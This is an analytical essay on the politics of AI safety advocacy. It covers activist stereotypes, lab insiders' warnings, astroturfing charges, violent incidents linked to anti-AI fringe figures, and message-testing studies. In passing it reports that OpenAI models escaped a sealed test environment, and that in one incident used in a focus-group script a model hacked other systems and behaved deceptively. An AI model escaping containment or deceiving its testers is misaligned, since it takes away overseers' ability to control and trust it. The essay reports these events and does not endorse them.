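People can support a cause but dislike the people who campaign for it. *The Ironic Impact of Activists* (Bashir, Lockwood, Chasteen and colleagues, 2013) tested whether that dislike makes the campaigners less persuasive. The researchers first asked 228 Americans, recruited online, to describe typical feminists and environmentalists. According to Pacific Standard's *Environmentalism?*, the answers were overwhelmingly negative, and the most common included "man-hating", "unhygienic" and "tree-hugger". In a separate study, 62 undergraduates were less interested in befriending activists who staged rallies than those who raised money or organized social events.

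Jarrett (2014), in *Activists have an image problem, say social psychologists*, describes how the team then tested persuasion. Some students read about a feminist who took part in rallies, and others about one who held social events to raise money. All of them then read an article, supposedly by that feminist, about the obstacles women face. Students who had read about the rallies were less inclined to support women's rights initiatives. A statistical analysis suggested that this was because they saw the writer as militant or eccentric.

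Another experiment repeated the test with 140 Americans, again recruited online. All of them read an article by an environmentalist on climate change and sustainable living. For a third of them, the writer's profile included the line "I hold rallies outside chemical research labs". Another third read that the writer organized social events to raise money for local groups, and the last third read nothing about activism. The rally organizer motivated people less than either of the other two writers. This was partly because, again according to the statistical analysis, readers didn't want to associate with such a person.

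This is the best experimental reason to worry about the label, but it is fairly thin. The 140 participants were split into three groups of fewer than 50, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The environmental experiment found the same pattern as the feminist one, but the same team ran both, and no independent group seems to have published a direct replication. The researchers also measured what people said they intended to do just after reading, such as recycling more. Voting for a candidate who wants to regulate AI takes less personal change than adopting an environmentalist's habits, so dislike of the messenger may affect votes less.

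Bashir and colleagues varied the activists' tactics but not their allies. Their results suggest that a rally outside an AI laboratory could put people off, since it closely resembles the tactics in the profile that did worst. The results are much weaker evidence about a joint letter with the actors' union. Having actors as allies might even help, because many people would enjoy meeting an actor.

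Some stereotypes of activists are positive. Burrows, Selvanathan and Lickel (2023) compared the stereotypes of activists from advantaged and disadvantaged groups, and in their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology they advise organizers to use the positive ones. The distinction between the two groups could matter for the alliance, because audiences may judge a voice actor who campaigns against voice cloning to defend a livelihood quite differently from a well-paid AI researcher who takes up the same cause on someone else's behalf.

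It is also unclear how well findings about feminists and environmentalists apply to AI safety advocates. Participants already had a vivid picture of both kinds of activist, but most people probably have none of an AI safety advocate. There is therefore less of a stereotype to trigger, but the first advocates people notice could create one. A better test would show people the same warning about AI, attributed to an engineer, a union official or a protester, with and without the others as co-signers.

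### AI researchers and lab employees

The anti-technology label is hardest to apply to people who build AI, and in 2026 many of them gave warnings much like those of safety advocates. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. Shortly before the letter, two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a sealed test environment.

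When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, colleagues who still worked there publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent and said Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Joe Benton, a safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Leaders of the companies went further than their employees had in July. Some were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up by the time of the AP-NORC poll, according to Ortutay and Sanders.

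Support from people who build AI is the main counterweight to the reputational worry. The claim that only technophobes want to slow AI down is harder to defend when OpenAI's chief scientist wants the government to prepare for a slowdown. Critics can and do question the companies' motives, but it is unconvincing to accuse someone who has spent a career developing technology of being afraid of it.

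The protection covers only what the lab employees asked for, which was ways to control the pace of development. A safety group can't cite the more than 1,100 insiders in support of the artists' demands for a ban on synthetic performers, payment for training data or a boycott of AI art. Even the Pro-Human AI Declaration's prohibition on superintelligence goes well beyond support for pacing tools. The insiders' support may also persuade the public less than it persuades other engineers, since three-quarters of Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies. Union members who already suspect the safety camp of being too close to the industry may be more worried than reassured by the leaders' agreement.

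The letter also doesn't show that researchers are comfortable with the alliance, because signing a statement alongside colleagues is very different from signing one alongside a teachers' union and Steve Bannon. The timing is a little reassuring, since the Declaration had been public for four months by July. A letter on the same theme would probably have attracted fewer engineers if the Declaration had made the subject embarrassing among them. But the escape of two models was a far more pressing reason to sign, and the signers were self-selected, so the letter can't show what their colleagues think. Only a survey could establish whether lab employees trust a safety group less once it campaigns with artists.

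### Officials and their staff

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), the AI policy writer Anton Leicht made the most careful case that the safety field would lose its influence over policy through popular campaigning. Leicht thought a mass movement would put the field's two assets at risk, its high reputation among experts and real public sympathy.

Leicht argues that protests could damage the reputation of AI safety experts. Few people know the case for AI safety in detail, so most will judge it by whatever is most visible, and protests are more visible than research or quiet negotiation. A movement that wants attention needs simple claims, awkward allies and some overzealous publicity. Whenever it blunders, opponents will blame everyone who works on AI safety, and shared funders will make the two easy to link. Leicht's precedent is the downfall of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency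 entrepreneur and effective altruist donor. In Leicht's view it hurt the field badly, even though the media covered his connection to the field less than they cover visible protests. Research on protest movements suggests that radicals can help moderates as long as the public sees the two as clearly separate, but Leicht doubts the public would see them that way if the same donors had set up both.

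The argument about public sympathy concerns astroturfing. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws from a bill. Leicht attributes this partly to public opposition that legislators believed was genuine, voiced by figures such as Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn. In his account, 5,000 angry callers matter to a politician more as a sign of a much larger public mood than for their votes. If it turns out that a donor organized them, they are no longer evidence of that mood, and opponents can start to dismiss people who called on their own. PauseAI also opposed the moratorium, but Leicht thought its role was too small compared with Bannon's for anyone to exploit.

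Neither argument is against artists or unions themselves. Leicht liked the idea of narrow groups that speak for a real constituency, and gave artists and copyright as an example. He objected to a broad movement under the name of AI safety, partly because he expected other causes to take it over.

The events of 2026 are evidence against at least the strong form of the argument about expert reputation. By September the movement was highly visible. The Declaration had been out for six months, Humans First had quarreled in public, and protesters had gathered at data centers. Yet within about 48 hours of Coxon's post, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", while Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. If the protests had destroyed the experts' credibility, Cruz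 could easily have dismissed the warning.

The backlash may have helped. Lichtenberg notes that when Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers of AI, there was no public backlash to build on, so he had to persuade people on the merits alone. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million views, a small fraction of Coxon's audience. Opposition to data centers was only starting to become a majority view in February and March. But Lichtenberg also offers a less flattering explanation, an "availability cascade", in which a claim comes to seem plausible because people keep hearing it. Some of the apparent agreement in September may have come from such a cascade, and politicians may lose interest once the repetition stops.

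A better defense of Leicht is that the warning that impressed Cruz came from inside a laboratory, and its supporters were working researchers with no visible part in the protests. They may have kept their standing because officials could tell them apart from the movement, which is the separation Leicht said moderates need.

AI safety advocates had little reputation left to lose among officials who were already hostile. *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'* (Bove, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Sacks called the doomer outlook a "self-inflicted injury" for the United States. He also warned of a "fit of pessimism" and cited Sanders's call for a moratorium on building data centers. As Leicht had predicted, Sacks treated different objections to AI as one mood. But he spoke at Davos a few days before the New Orleans meeting, so the Declaration did not influence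 his remarks.

Leicht was largely right about how opponents would use accusations of astroturfing. The attacks on Humans First closely matched his prediction, including the focus on donors and conservative figureheads. It is much less certain that the attacks made officials discount public opinion. A legislator who distrusts Humans First can still look at independent polls, such as the AP-NORC poll in which 54 percent of Republicans said AI was moving too fast.

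Polls are less useful for showing how much people care, since it takes no effort to tell an interviewer that you are "very concerned." Politicians judge intensity by phone calls, crowded town halls and protests, and a charge of astroturfing can discredit that evidence. The charge doesn't always succeed, and the opposition to data centers is an example. Gallup and the Economist/YouGov poll both found that at least 71 percent of Americans opposed having one built nearby. Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026, according to figures Lichtenberg cites from Data Center Watch. That summer two governors who had welcomed the industry, the Republican Greg Abbott of Texas and the Democrat Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, moved to pause or restrict construction. They evidently believed the anger was real. But much of it is about electricity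 bills, and a governor can take that seriously without believing that voters care about superintelligence.

All this evidence comes from what politicians do and say in public. Their staff decide which letters and briefings reach them, and rarely explain those choices. No survey seems to have asked staff whether a union's name on a safety group's letter makes them more or less likely to read it.

### Funders

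Donors to safety groups have some reason to fear the anti-technology label, because a campaign's reputation can spread to everything else they support. For that reason, Leicht urged them to distance themselves "very clearly" from movement-building. Open Philanthropy showed similar caution when it answered Sacks by praising technology. Other funders seem less worried, judging by the Center for AI Safety's loan to Humans First and Omidyar Network's support for work in both camps.

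Investors in AI companies treat the backlash as a business risk. Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors* notes that SpaceX's prospectus warns of "societal concerns or unrest" that could lead to restrictions on AI. Morgan Stanley's strategists found that public anger was a major topic in their meetings with investors, who worried most about job losses and electric bills but kept investing. The article cites the Luddites as an example of resistance that failed, and nuclear power as a technology that public protest helped slow for decades. Investors mainly need to know which of these the AI backlash will resemble, so it hardly matters to them whether its members are respectable.

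That is weak evidence about philanthropists, who must decide whether to fund the campaigning themselves. Donors rarely publish their reasons for turning down a grant, so a safety group that lost funding because of its allies might never learn why.

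## What happens when someone on the fringe turns to violence?

Violence by one frightened person could hurt AI safety advocates more than any alliance with a union. In November 2025 a founder of a small protest group allegedly threatened to kill OpenAI employees. In April 2026 another man allegedly firebombed the home of the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Both had said they feared AI would kill everyone. Separately, a safety organization parted with its new spokesman over remarks about burning down laboratories.

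### John Sherman's remarks

In 2025 the Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a television journalist turned podcast host, to carry its message beyond researchers and officials. Its announcement, *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*, named him its national spokesman and quoted him as saying that extinction meant "your family and everyone you know and love, slaughtered".

A little over two weeks later, the center dropped Sherman after clips surfaced from a podcast in which he said that going to the country's AI laboratories to "burn them down" would be the "proper reaction" to the race between them. According to Transformer, the center said the "connotation" of such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that people who learned their lives were at risk would reasonably want to shut AI down.

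The decision angered some of the center's natural supporters. On a discussion board for effective altruists, a user called dirk said the center had given in to a "pressure campaign", and read Sherman's remark as a prediction of what an informed public would do. Another user replied that a public speaker also addresses people who are impressionable or unwell. Sherman's defenders are right that he didn't instruct anyone to act, but "proper" expresses approval, so his remark is hard to read as only a prediction. The center can't have been surprised by his tone, since it had itself published his line about slaughter, but it evidently thought that a spokesman could describe a massacre and should not endorse arson.

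### The lockdown at OpenAI

Stop AI is a small group in the San Francisco Bay Area that has blockaded OpenAI's doors. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded it in 2024 after a period in PauseAI. They had wanted to break the law in their protests, which PauseAI forbids. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's separate American organization, told Fortune, "I kicked them out" (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*).

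On November 21, 2025, OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to stay inside. Shortly before 11 a.m., someone had called the police about a man making threats near the company's offices, and an internal message said a person from Stop AI wanted to hurt staff, according to WIRED. The company told employees to take off their badges when they left. A senior member of its security team said there was no sign of an active threat.

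Stop AI named the man as Kirchner the next day. The group said he had assaulted a member earlier that week for refusing him access to its money, and had renounced nonviolence. Stop AI expelled him, told the police he might be dangerous to AI developers, and later warned the companies. Callers told the police that he had threatened to "murder people" at OpenAI's offices, though Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat. He was due in court that day over an earlier blockade of OpenAI, and a judge issued a warrant when he did not appear. Kirchner was still missing in mid-April 2026.

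PauseAI's American branch condemned the threat and called Stop AI "a completely separate organization". It acknowledged one joint protest with Kirchner outside OpenAI in February 2024, before Stop AI existed. Critics saw the case as part of a pattern. The conservative magazine City Journal called it "an apparent escalation in anti-AI radicalism". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had already mapped the safety movement's donors, collected Stop AI's slogans in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, including "Close OpenAI or We're All Gonna Die!" She noted that Stop AI, unlike most of the movement, had no billionaire funding.

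Stop AI has since said that it "always adhered to nonviolent activism" and that it removed both founders in 2025. But in September 2024 Reichstadter wrote that if the world took precautions in proportion to the danger, many AGI developers "would have a bullet put through their head", and he remained an organizer into 2025.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In *Criminal Complaint*, FBI special agent Villalobos (2026) gave a sworn account of the events of April 10, 2026. At about 3:37 a.m., Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighboring houses that Altman owns, setting fire to the top of a driveway gate. At about 5 a.m., he struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told guards he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there with kerosene, a lighter and incendiary devices. Nobody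 was hurt.

He also carried a document in three parts. One listed names and addresses of AI executives, board members and investors, and referred to advocating "for others to kill and commit crimes". Another was titled "Some more words on the matter of our impending extinction". The last was a letter to Altman in case he survived.

Moreno-Gama faces federal charges of attempted destruction of property by explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, a term that covers firebombs. California charged him separately, and on May 5 he pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson, Newsday (2026) reported. His lawyer says he was in acute psychosis at the time. As of July 8, the state case had not reached trial, and a judge had set a preliminary hearing for August 19, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov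 cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears* (2026).

His known links to safety groups were limited. He had joined PauseAI's public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. PauseAI said none of them explicitly called for violence. In one, from December 2025, he wrote that "it's time to actually act". He had also joined Stop AI's online forum and asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI says that it told him yes and that he then stopped posting. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

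News coverage still connected them with the attack despite their denials. Elmore had been traveling to Washington for a lawful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, but ended up answering reporters' questions about a firebombing. She told Goldman that she felt "really smeared". Some members of Stop AI worried about being too closely associated with the attack. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) accepted that questions about AI safety were legitimate but urged activists, researchers and policymakers to tone down their "doomer rhetoric". Altman was more conciliatory. He suggested that a critical magazine profile might have played a part, but also wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified", as SFist (2026) reported.

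Some of the public cheered, and Transformer found Instagram users asking, under their own names, how to contribute to the suspect's bail. People in the safety movement were quick to condemn him. A handful of jokes can't show how many people approved, but AI was already unpopular. *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise* (Nolan, 2026) cites an NBC News poll from that March in which 26 percent of voters viewed AI positively and 46 percent negatively.

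### Can radicals help moderates?

The radical flank effect is the influence, good or bad, that a movement's most extreme members have on support for its moderates. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a nonprofit that studies protest, described both effects in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. Radicals can draw attention to a subject so that "all boats rise", but they can also leave the whole movement "tarnished", particularly if they turn violent.

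The benefit is thought to come from contrast, since a group that writes to legislators looks reasonable next to one that chains doors shut. That contrast is lost if people see both groups as one movement, because they then take the man with the firebomb as typical of its members.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments, with 2,772 participants in total, on how contrast with a more radical faction affects support for a moderate one. Participants read about both factions, in the animal rights movement in one experiment and the climate movement in the other. The description of the moderates never changed. When the other faction used radical tactics, such as property destruction or violence, participants saw the moderates as less radical, identified with them more and supported them more.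 A radical agenda without radical tactics had no such effect.

Real protests have produced a similar but weaker result. *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (Ostarek et al., 2024) reports on a survey of 1,415 people in Britain, taken before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, London's orbital motorway, in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much milder group, rose from about 50 to 53 percent. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were more likely to have become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The same people answered both times, which strengthens the finding, but the survey had no comparison group that missed the protests, so other news that week could have contributed.

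Insulate Britain, which also blocked major roads, is a looser example. The public disliked its tactics, and the group said it had failed. But Transformer reports that Social Change Lab credits it with greatly raising the profile of home insulation, after which more moderate groups won policy changes. A case study like this can't show that the moderates would have failed without the roadblocks.

These findings apply fairly well to Stop AI's blockades, which resemble the British protests. They apply poorly to the firebombing, because Just Stop Oil blocked traffic and did not try to kill anyone. The experiments did cover violence, but only in written scenarios that clearly labeled two factions and included no hostile commentator claiming they were the same people.

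Outside a laboratory, AI safety groups are hard to tell apart. PauseAI and Stop AI have similar names, and Stop AI's founders came out of PauseAI. The Future of Life Institute is PauseAI's largest single funder, and Leicht expected shared funding like this to blur the line between moderates and radicals. A hostile writer could therefore link Moreno-Gama to PauseAI's chat server, the server to the institute, and the institute to the unions that signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Those links are almost enough for guilt by association, though the argument would be very unfair because anyone could join the server.

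Elmore expects the problem to shrink as people learn more about AI and find it harder to paint every group "with one brush". The general cause has kept public support so far. Five months after the attack, most Americans still told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. But the poll did not ask about safety groups. Only surveys of their reputation before and after April 10 could show whether the attack hurt them.

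### Does talk of extinction make people violent?

Weiss-Blatt told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalize "young, anxious followers" even when nobody calls for violence. In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, Abrams (2026) writes that this happens because people who believe the end is near tolerate more risk and come to think that ordinary moral rules no longer apply. Abrams, a researcher on extremism at George Washington University, sees the same pattern in the Islamic State and among white supremacists who want to hasten society's collapse. Kirchner used similar reasoning on Sherman's podcast in 2024, saying that a criminal record doesn't matter "if we're going to be dead here pretty soon". He was talking about arrests at protests, but his argument doesn't obviously exclude more serious crimes.

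But very many people hear these warnings, and almost none become violent. Most Americans in Quinnipiac's September poll were at least somewhat concerned about human survival. Transformer adds that decades of climate warnings have not led to the violence against oil executives that we would expect if such messages reliably radicalized people. Moreno-Gama's case also has other possible causes. His lawyer cites psychosis, and Lubrano (2026), in *A Silent Escalation*, notes reports that he was inspired by Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing a health insurance executive in a case unrelated to AI.

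Safety advocates also don't control how other people talk about AI's dangers. Abrams's examples of doom-laden speech come mostly from people who run or fund technology companies, including Altman and Elon Musk. Even if PauseAI softened every slogan, an anxious 20-year-old could still hear from the head of an AI company that the technology might go badly wrong.

What advocates should do depends heavily on whether the warnings are true. Weiss-Blatt considers the feared future imaginary, so in her view advocates would lose nothing by dropping the warnings. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent can't accept that, any more than a doctor would withhold a grave diagnosis because one patient in a million might react violently. But advocates, like doctors, can choose their words. They can say that superintelligence might kill everyone without calling engineers murderers, which Stop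 AI did when it accused OpenAI of the "attempted murder" of every living thing. That accusation adds no evidence, and it makes violence sound like self-defense.

The rival view is that angry people need something useful to do. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's current leaders, told Goldman that the attack made nonviolent organizing more important, "to give people something other than violence to do". Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, argues that most people who worry about AI are peaceful, and that officials who ignore or repress them may deepen the resentment that extremists exploit. Australia's Lowy Institute likewise treats PauseAI and Stop AI as expressions of public concern, not extremism.

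Neither accused man fits this view neatly. Kirchner had opportunities to protest for years and, by Stop AI's account, gave up on nonviolence anyway. Moreno-Gama found two organized groups but never became closely involved in either. But nobody can count the people who would have done something worse if they hadn't been able to join a march or meet with a congressional aide.

Being part of a group did have one visible benefit in Kirchner's case, because the people around him noticed the change and told the police. In Moreno-Gama's case, the threat of a ban kept violent talk off Stop AI's forum, but the group does not mention warning anyone in its account. The two explanations are compatible, since frightening language may supply a motive while a functioning group makes it less likely that anyone acts on it. Testing either would require knowing how often such attacks happen, and Lubrano points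 out that no comprehensive database of anti-technology violence exists.

### Did artists and workers add to the danger?

The available evidence points to extinction warnings rather than the creative and labor backlash. Kirchner told an interviewer, "Our primary concern is extinction." Moreno-Gama wrote about "impending extinction", not copyright or wages, and Sherman has called existential risk his main concern. Kirchner also mentioned jobs in an old Stop AI press release, saying he would find life "not worth living" if AI took over people's jobs and scientific discoveries. But neither he nor Moreno-Gama has any reported tie to a union or an artists' group.

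Other grievances about AI can accompany violence. According to AlterNet, two self-described "ecofascists" who attacked a San Diego mosque cited "AI slop", a phrase that artists use constantly. On April 6, days before the attack on Altman's home, someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis city councilor. Lubrano says the shooting was reportedly linked to a data center. The Spectator describes a diffuse anger at modern life that borrows "whatever vocabulary happens to be available". That may be right about the mosque attack, where AI can hardly have been the main motive, but it is less convincing about Moreno-Gama, whose choice of target followed directly from his stated beliefs.

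In these cases, the reputational risk falls mostly on the labor and creative groups. An actors' union that joins a safety group takes on some risk that critics will connect it with the next person who attacks an AI laboratory in the name of human survival. Because the union's members mostly want contracts, the safety group takes on much less risk from the union.

Unions may make peaceful action more credible. A screenwriter who fears replacement can strike, bargain and sometimes win, which the Luddites had no lawful way to do. Lubrano told Goldman that the Luddites turned to violence after nobody heard their concerns. Someone who expects extinction within a few years has no employer to bargain with, and a march that ends without a treaty can feel like a defeat. Working alongside people who win smaller, more immediate victories might make that easier to bear, though it won't satisfy anyone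 who thinks there is no time for incremental progress.

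## How much grassroots reach do artists and workers bring?

Protests against superintelligence have drawn small crowds. About 300 people came to PauseAI's protest in London in February 2026, the group's largest up to then, and the organizers called it a major step forward. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology entrepreneur on the discussion site LessWrong, contrasts that turnout with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town, where more than 1,800 people signed and stopped a proposed data center.

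The contrast is a little unfair, because signing takes much less effort than marching. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asking for a pause collected far more signatures than the Pennsylvania petition. But the post also counts more than 800 community groups organizing against data centers in 49 states, and no campaign about extinction seems to have nearly as many. These groups mostly object to electricity bills, water use and noise. Few of them are artists' groups or unions, so their numbers don't show how many people artists and unions could turn out.

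"Reach" can mean four things: audience (people who see a message), sympathy (people who agree with it or worry more afterward), action (people who sign, call, march or join), and action for the safety advocates' own demands. People who act for those demands, such as a halt to superintelligence, rather than for better contracts or a quieter neighborhood, are the hardest to find. An ally can bring one kind of reach without the others. For example, a musician with a million followers could give a safety group a large audience without adding any marchers.

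### Which messages make people want to act?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed American test in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They work for the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists concerned with AI safety; Blue State, a campaign agency; and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. Their paper names no funder. They surveyed 1,063 Americans online on October 20 and 21, 2025, using 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the participant picked the strongest and the weakest as a reason to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

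The message about jobs scored highest on average. The two messages about children also did well, and all three did so consistently. Existential risk scored lowest, ranking last or next to last in most demographic groups but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The message about weapons of mass destruction did best with Trump voters and the oldest participants.

This method only ranks messages, so it can't show how many people each one would persuade. Even the top message might get hardly anyone to pick up the phone, and the last might still persuade some people. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that messages about extinction do badly because people push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and respond best to things they can connect to their own lives. They concede that these explanations come from research on other subjects and that they have no direct experimental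 evidence for AI.

The study's focus groups complicate the good result for jobs. People cared deeply about losing work but rarely thought of it as a political matter, and they often believed it was up to them to retrain. A union could change this more than a slogan about jobs could, because it exists to turn private worries into shared demands and can already contact its members. But the study didn't compare union members with other workers.

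In a related survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, one of the groups Seismic identified as easiest to mobilize was educated, mostly white-collar city dwellers who use AI eagerly, fear for their jobs and protest more than average. A campaign for safer AI and secure work could appeal to them, but a boycott of AI tools probably would not.

### The British study that Andrew Ng cited

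Ng, who accused campaigners of shopping for alarming messages, attributed the evidence only to "a UK group". *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* almost certainly refers to a trial by Social Change Lab, a nonprofit that studies protest. The trial dates from March 2026, the month of Ng's letter, and had the same main result. In its funding request on Manifund, a website where donors support projects, the lab listed AI warfare among the harms it meant to test, and Ng mentions warfare. Ng's remark about jobs and children fits the American study better, so the letter may combine the two.

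The lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. It registered its plan in advance, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterward. According to the LessWrong post, environmental harm scored 100 on the lab's index, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. Because the top score is exactly 100, the lab probably scaled the index to the strongest message, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14 percent of readers would act. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

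More than a quarter of the participants also signed a real petition for AI regulation. This is the best evidence in any of these tests that people will act, and the petition asked for something safety advocates broadly want. But the figure covers everyone in the trial, so it doesn't show that people who read about the environment signed more often than people who read about extinction.

The British result is less encouraging for an alliance with labor than the American one. In Britain, jobs came well behind the environment. The American test had no environmental theme, which may be part of the reason jobs came first there. The two countries may also simply differ.

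Social Change Lab has a stake in the subject but no obvious reason to favor one answer. It asked for $52,750 on Manifund to study how to mobilize people around AI, and promised evidence that safety campaigners and their funders could use immediately. It listed the Joseph Rowntree Foundation and the Climate Emergency Fund among its recent supporters. The request doesn't show who paid for the trial.

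Another of the lab's trials, *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest* (Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), tested five ways of defending protest rights on about 3,500 British adults. Three led people to say they were more willing to act. Only one, which showed that protest works, changed what people did. It raised clicks through to a real petition or a tool for contacting members of Parliament by two percentage points. If campaigns about AI work the same way, a message that does well in a survey may add very few signatures. The result also suggests that unions could help by pointing to contracts they have already won, since a campaign against superintelligence has few victories of its own to cite.

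### Can concern about jobs lead to concern about catastrophe?

A recruit who cares only about jobs is of limited use to safety advocates. The research firm Engagious tested whether a script could shift people's worries about AI from the present to the future. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen, so researchers can see which lines please or annoy them.

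The script began with jobs, data centers, harm to children, dehumanization and privacy. It moved on to the dangers of powerful AI, and ended with six proposals:

- tests of AI systems by the Department of Energy
- compulsory reports of worrying incidents
- a "kill switch" for emergencies
- tighter export controls on AI chips
- freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing
- more say for citizens over data centers

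In the July round, participants supported the proposals whether or not they feared a catastrophe. The script was less successful at making catastrophe seem plausible. It cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect".

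Of all the tests, this one comes closest to showing that people whose first concern is jobs or children will support the safety camp's demands. Even some conservative men who doubted that anything could restrain China mostly favored a binding international agreement. But the summary doesn't name the client, and it gives no participant numbers or dial scores, so readers can't check how large the effect was. Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds, and different people may have attended each round. Agreeing with a proposal in a focus group also doesn't commit participants to acting on it.

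An appeal to resentment of rich companies might also work across parties. Diffusion's *UK Compass* draws on five focus groups and a survey of 2,911 British adults, which YouGov ran for Diffusion in partnership with the Minderoo Foundation. It found that only one argument, that regulation would rein in the power of technology billionaires, appealed to supporters of both the Greens and Reform UK, a right-wing populist party. Unions can make that argument naturally, but safety groups that depend on a few wealthy donors would find it more awkward.

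### Do extinction stories distract people from present harms?

Artists and workers have their own reason to hesitate, because talk of extinction could draw attention away from their complaints. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in 2025. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* describes their three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, some about present harms such as discrimination and disinformation, and some about AI's benefits.

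The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them much more throughout. That should reassure a union whose members fear that Yudkowsky will drown them out. However, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, notes that the experiments leave open what happens to agendas, funding and regulators' attention. A parliamentary committee with one afternoon for AI, for example, can hear only a few witnesses, so testimony about catastrophe might displace testimony about present harms.

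Artists might also make the danger easier to picture. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports a test in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read stories about AI risks. All the stories increased concern, but those with identifiable victims did so more than those with statistics, apparently because readers found them more vivid. An actor whose voice a company has cloned is such a victim. Superintelligence has no identifiable victims yet, though, and a vivid story about a cloned voice may make people worry mainly about voice cloning.

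| Test | Participants | What it measured | Kind of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 Americans | Which messages people chose as reasons to act | Sympathy, and a guess about action |
| Social Change Lab's AI trial | 3,467 British adults | Willingness to act; signatures on a petition for AI regulation | Action, partly for safety demands |
| Engagious | American focus groups | Reactions to a script; support for six policies | Sympathy, including for safety demands |
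| Diffusion | 2,911 British adults and five focus groups | Reactions to arguments | Sympathy |
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 Americans and Britons | Concern about present and future harms | Sympathy |
| *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* | 1,794 people in three countries | Concern before and after a story | Sympathy |

These tests compared messages rather than the people delivering them, so a good score for a message about jobs doesn't show that a union's endorsement would help. A safety group could use the same message alone. The two American message tests also didn't treat artists' complaints about copyright or imitation as a separate theme. The evidence that workers bring reach is indirect, and there is even less evidence that artists do.

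### Online creators as messengers

Safety groups have reached more people by paying established creators than by publishing on their own channels. All the videos on ControlAI's YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026 received just over 8,000 views in total, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator received 1.6 million views, and an episode of Hank Green's science program SciShow that ControlAI sponsored received 1.8 million.

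The Future of Life Institute had also funded 30 media projects by April 2026 and said it planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley trained about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks. Fellows had to devote 60 percent of their output during the program to AI's effects on society, but they could meet that quota with videos about automation at work that never mentioned extinction.

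Safety groups mostly approach science educators and creators who already post about AI, rather than the illustrators and actors in the creative backlash. These educators and creators can still reach people whom safety groups miss. Janet Oganah, one of the Berkeley fellows, posts on TikTok about AI and work. Her followers are about 70 percent women and include many people in East Africa and the African diaspora.

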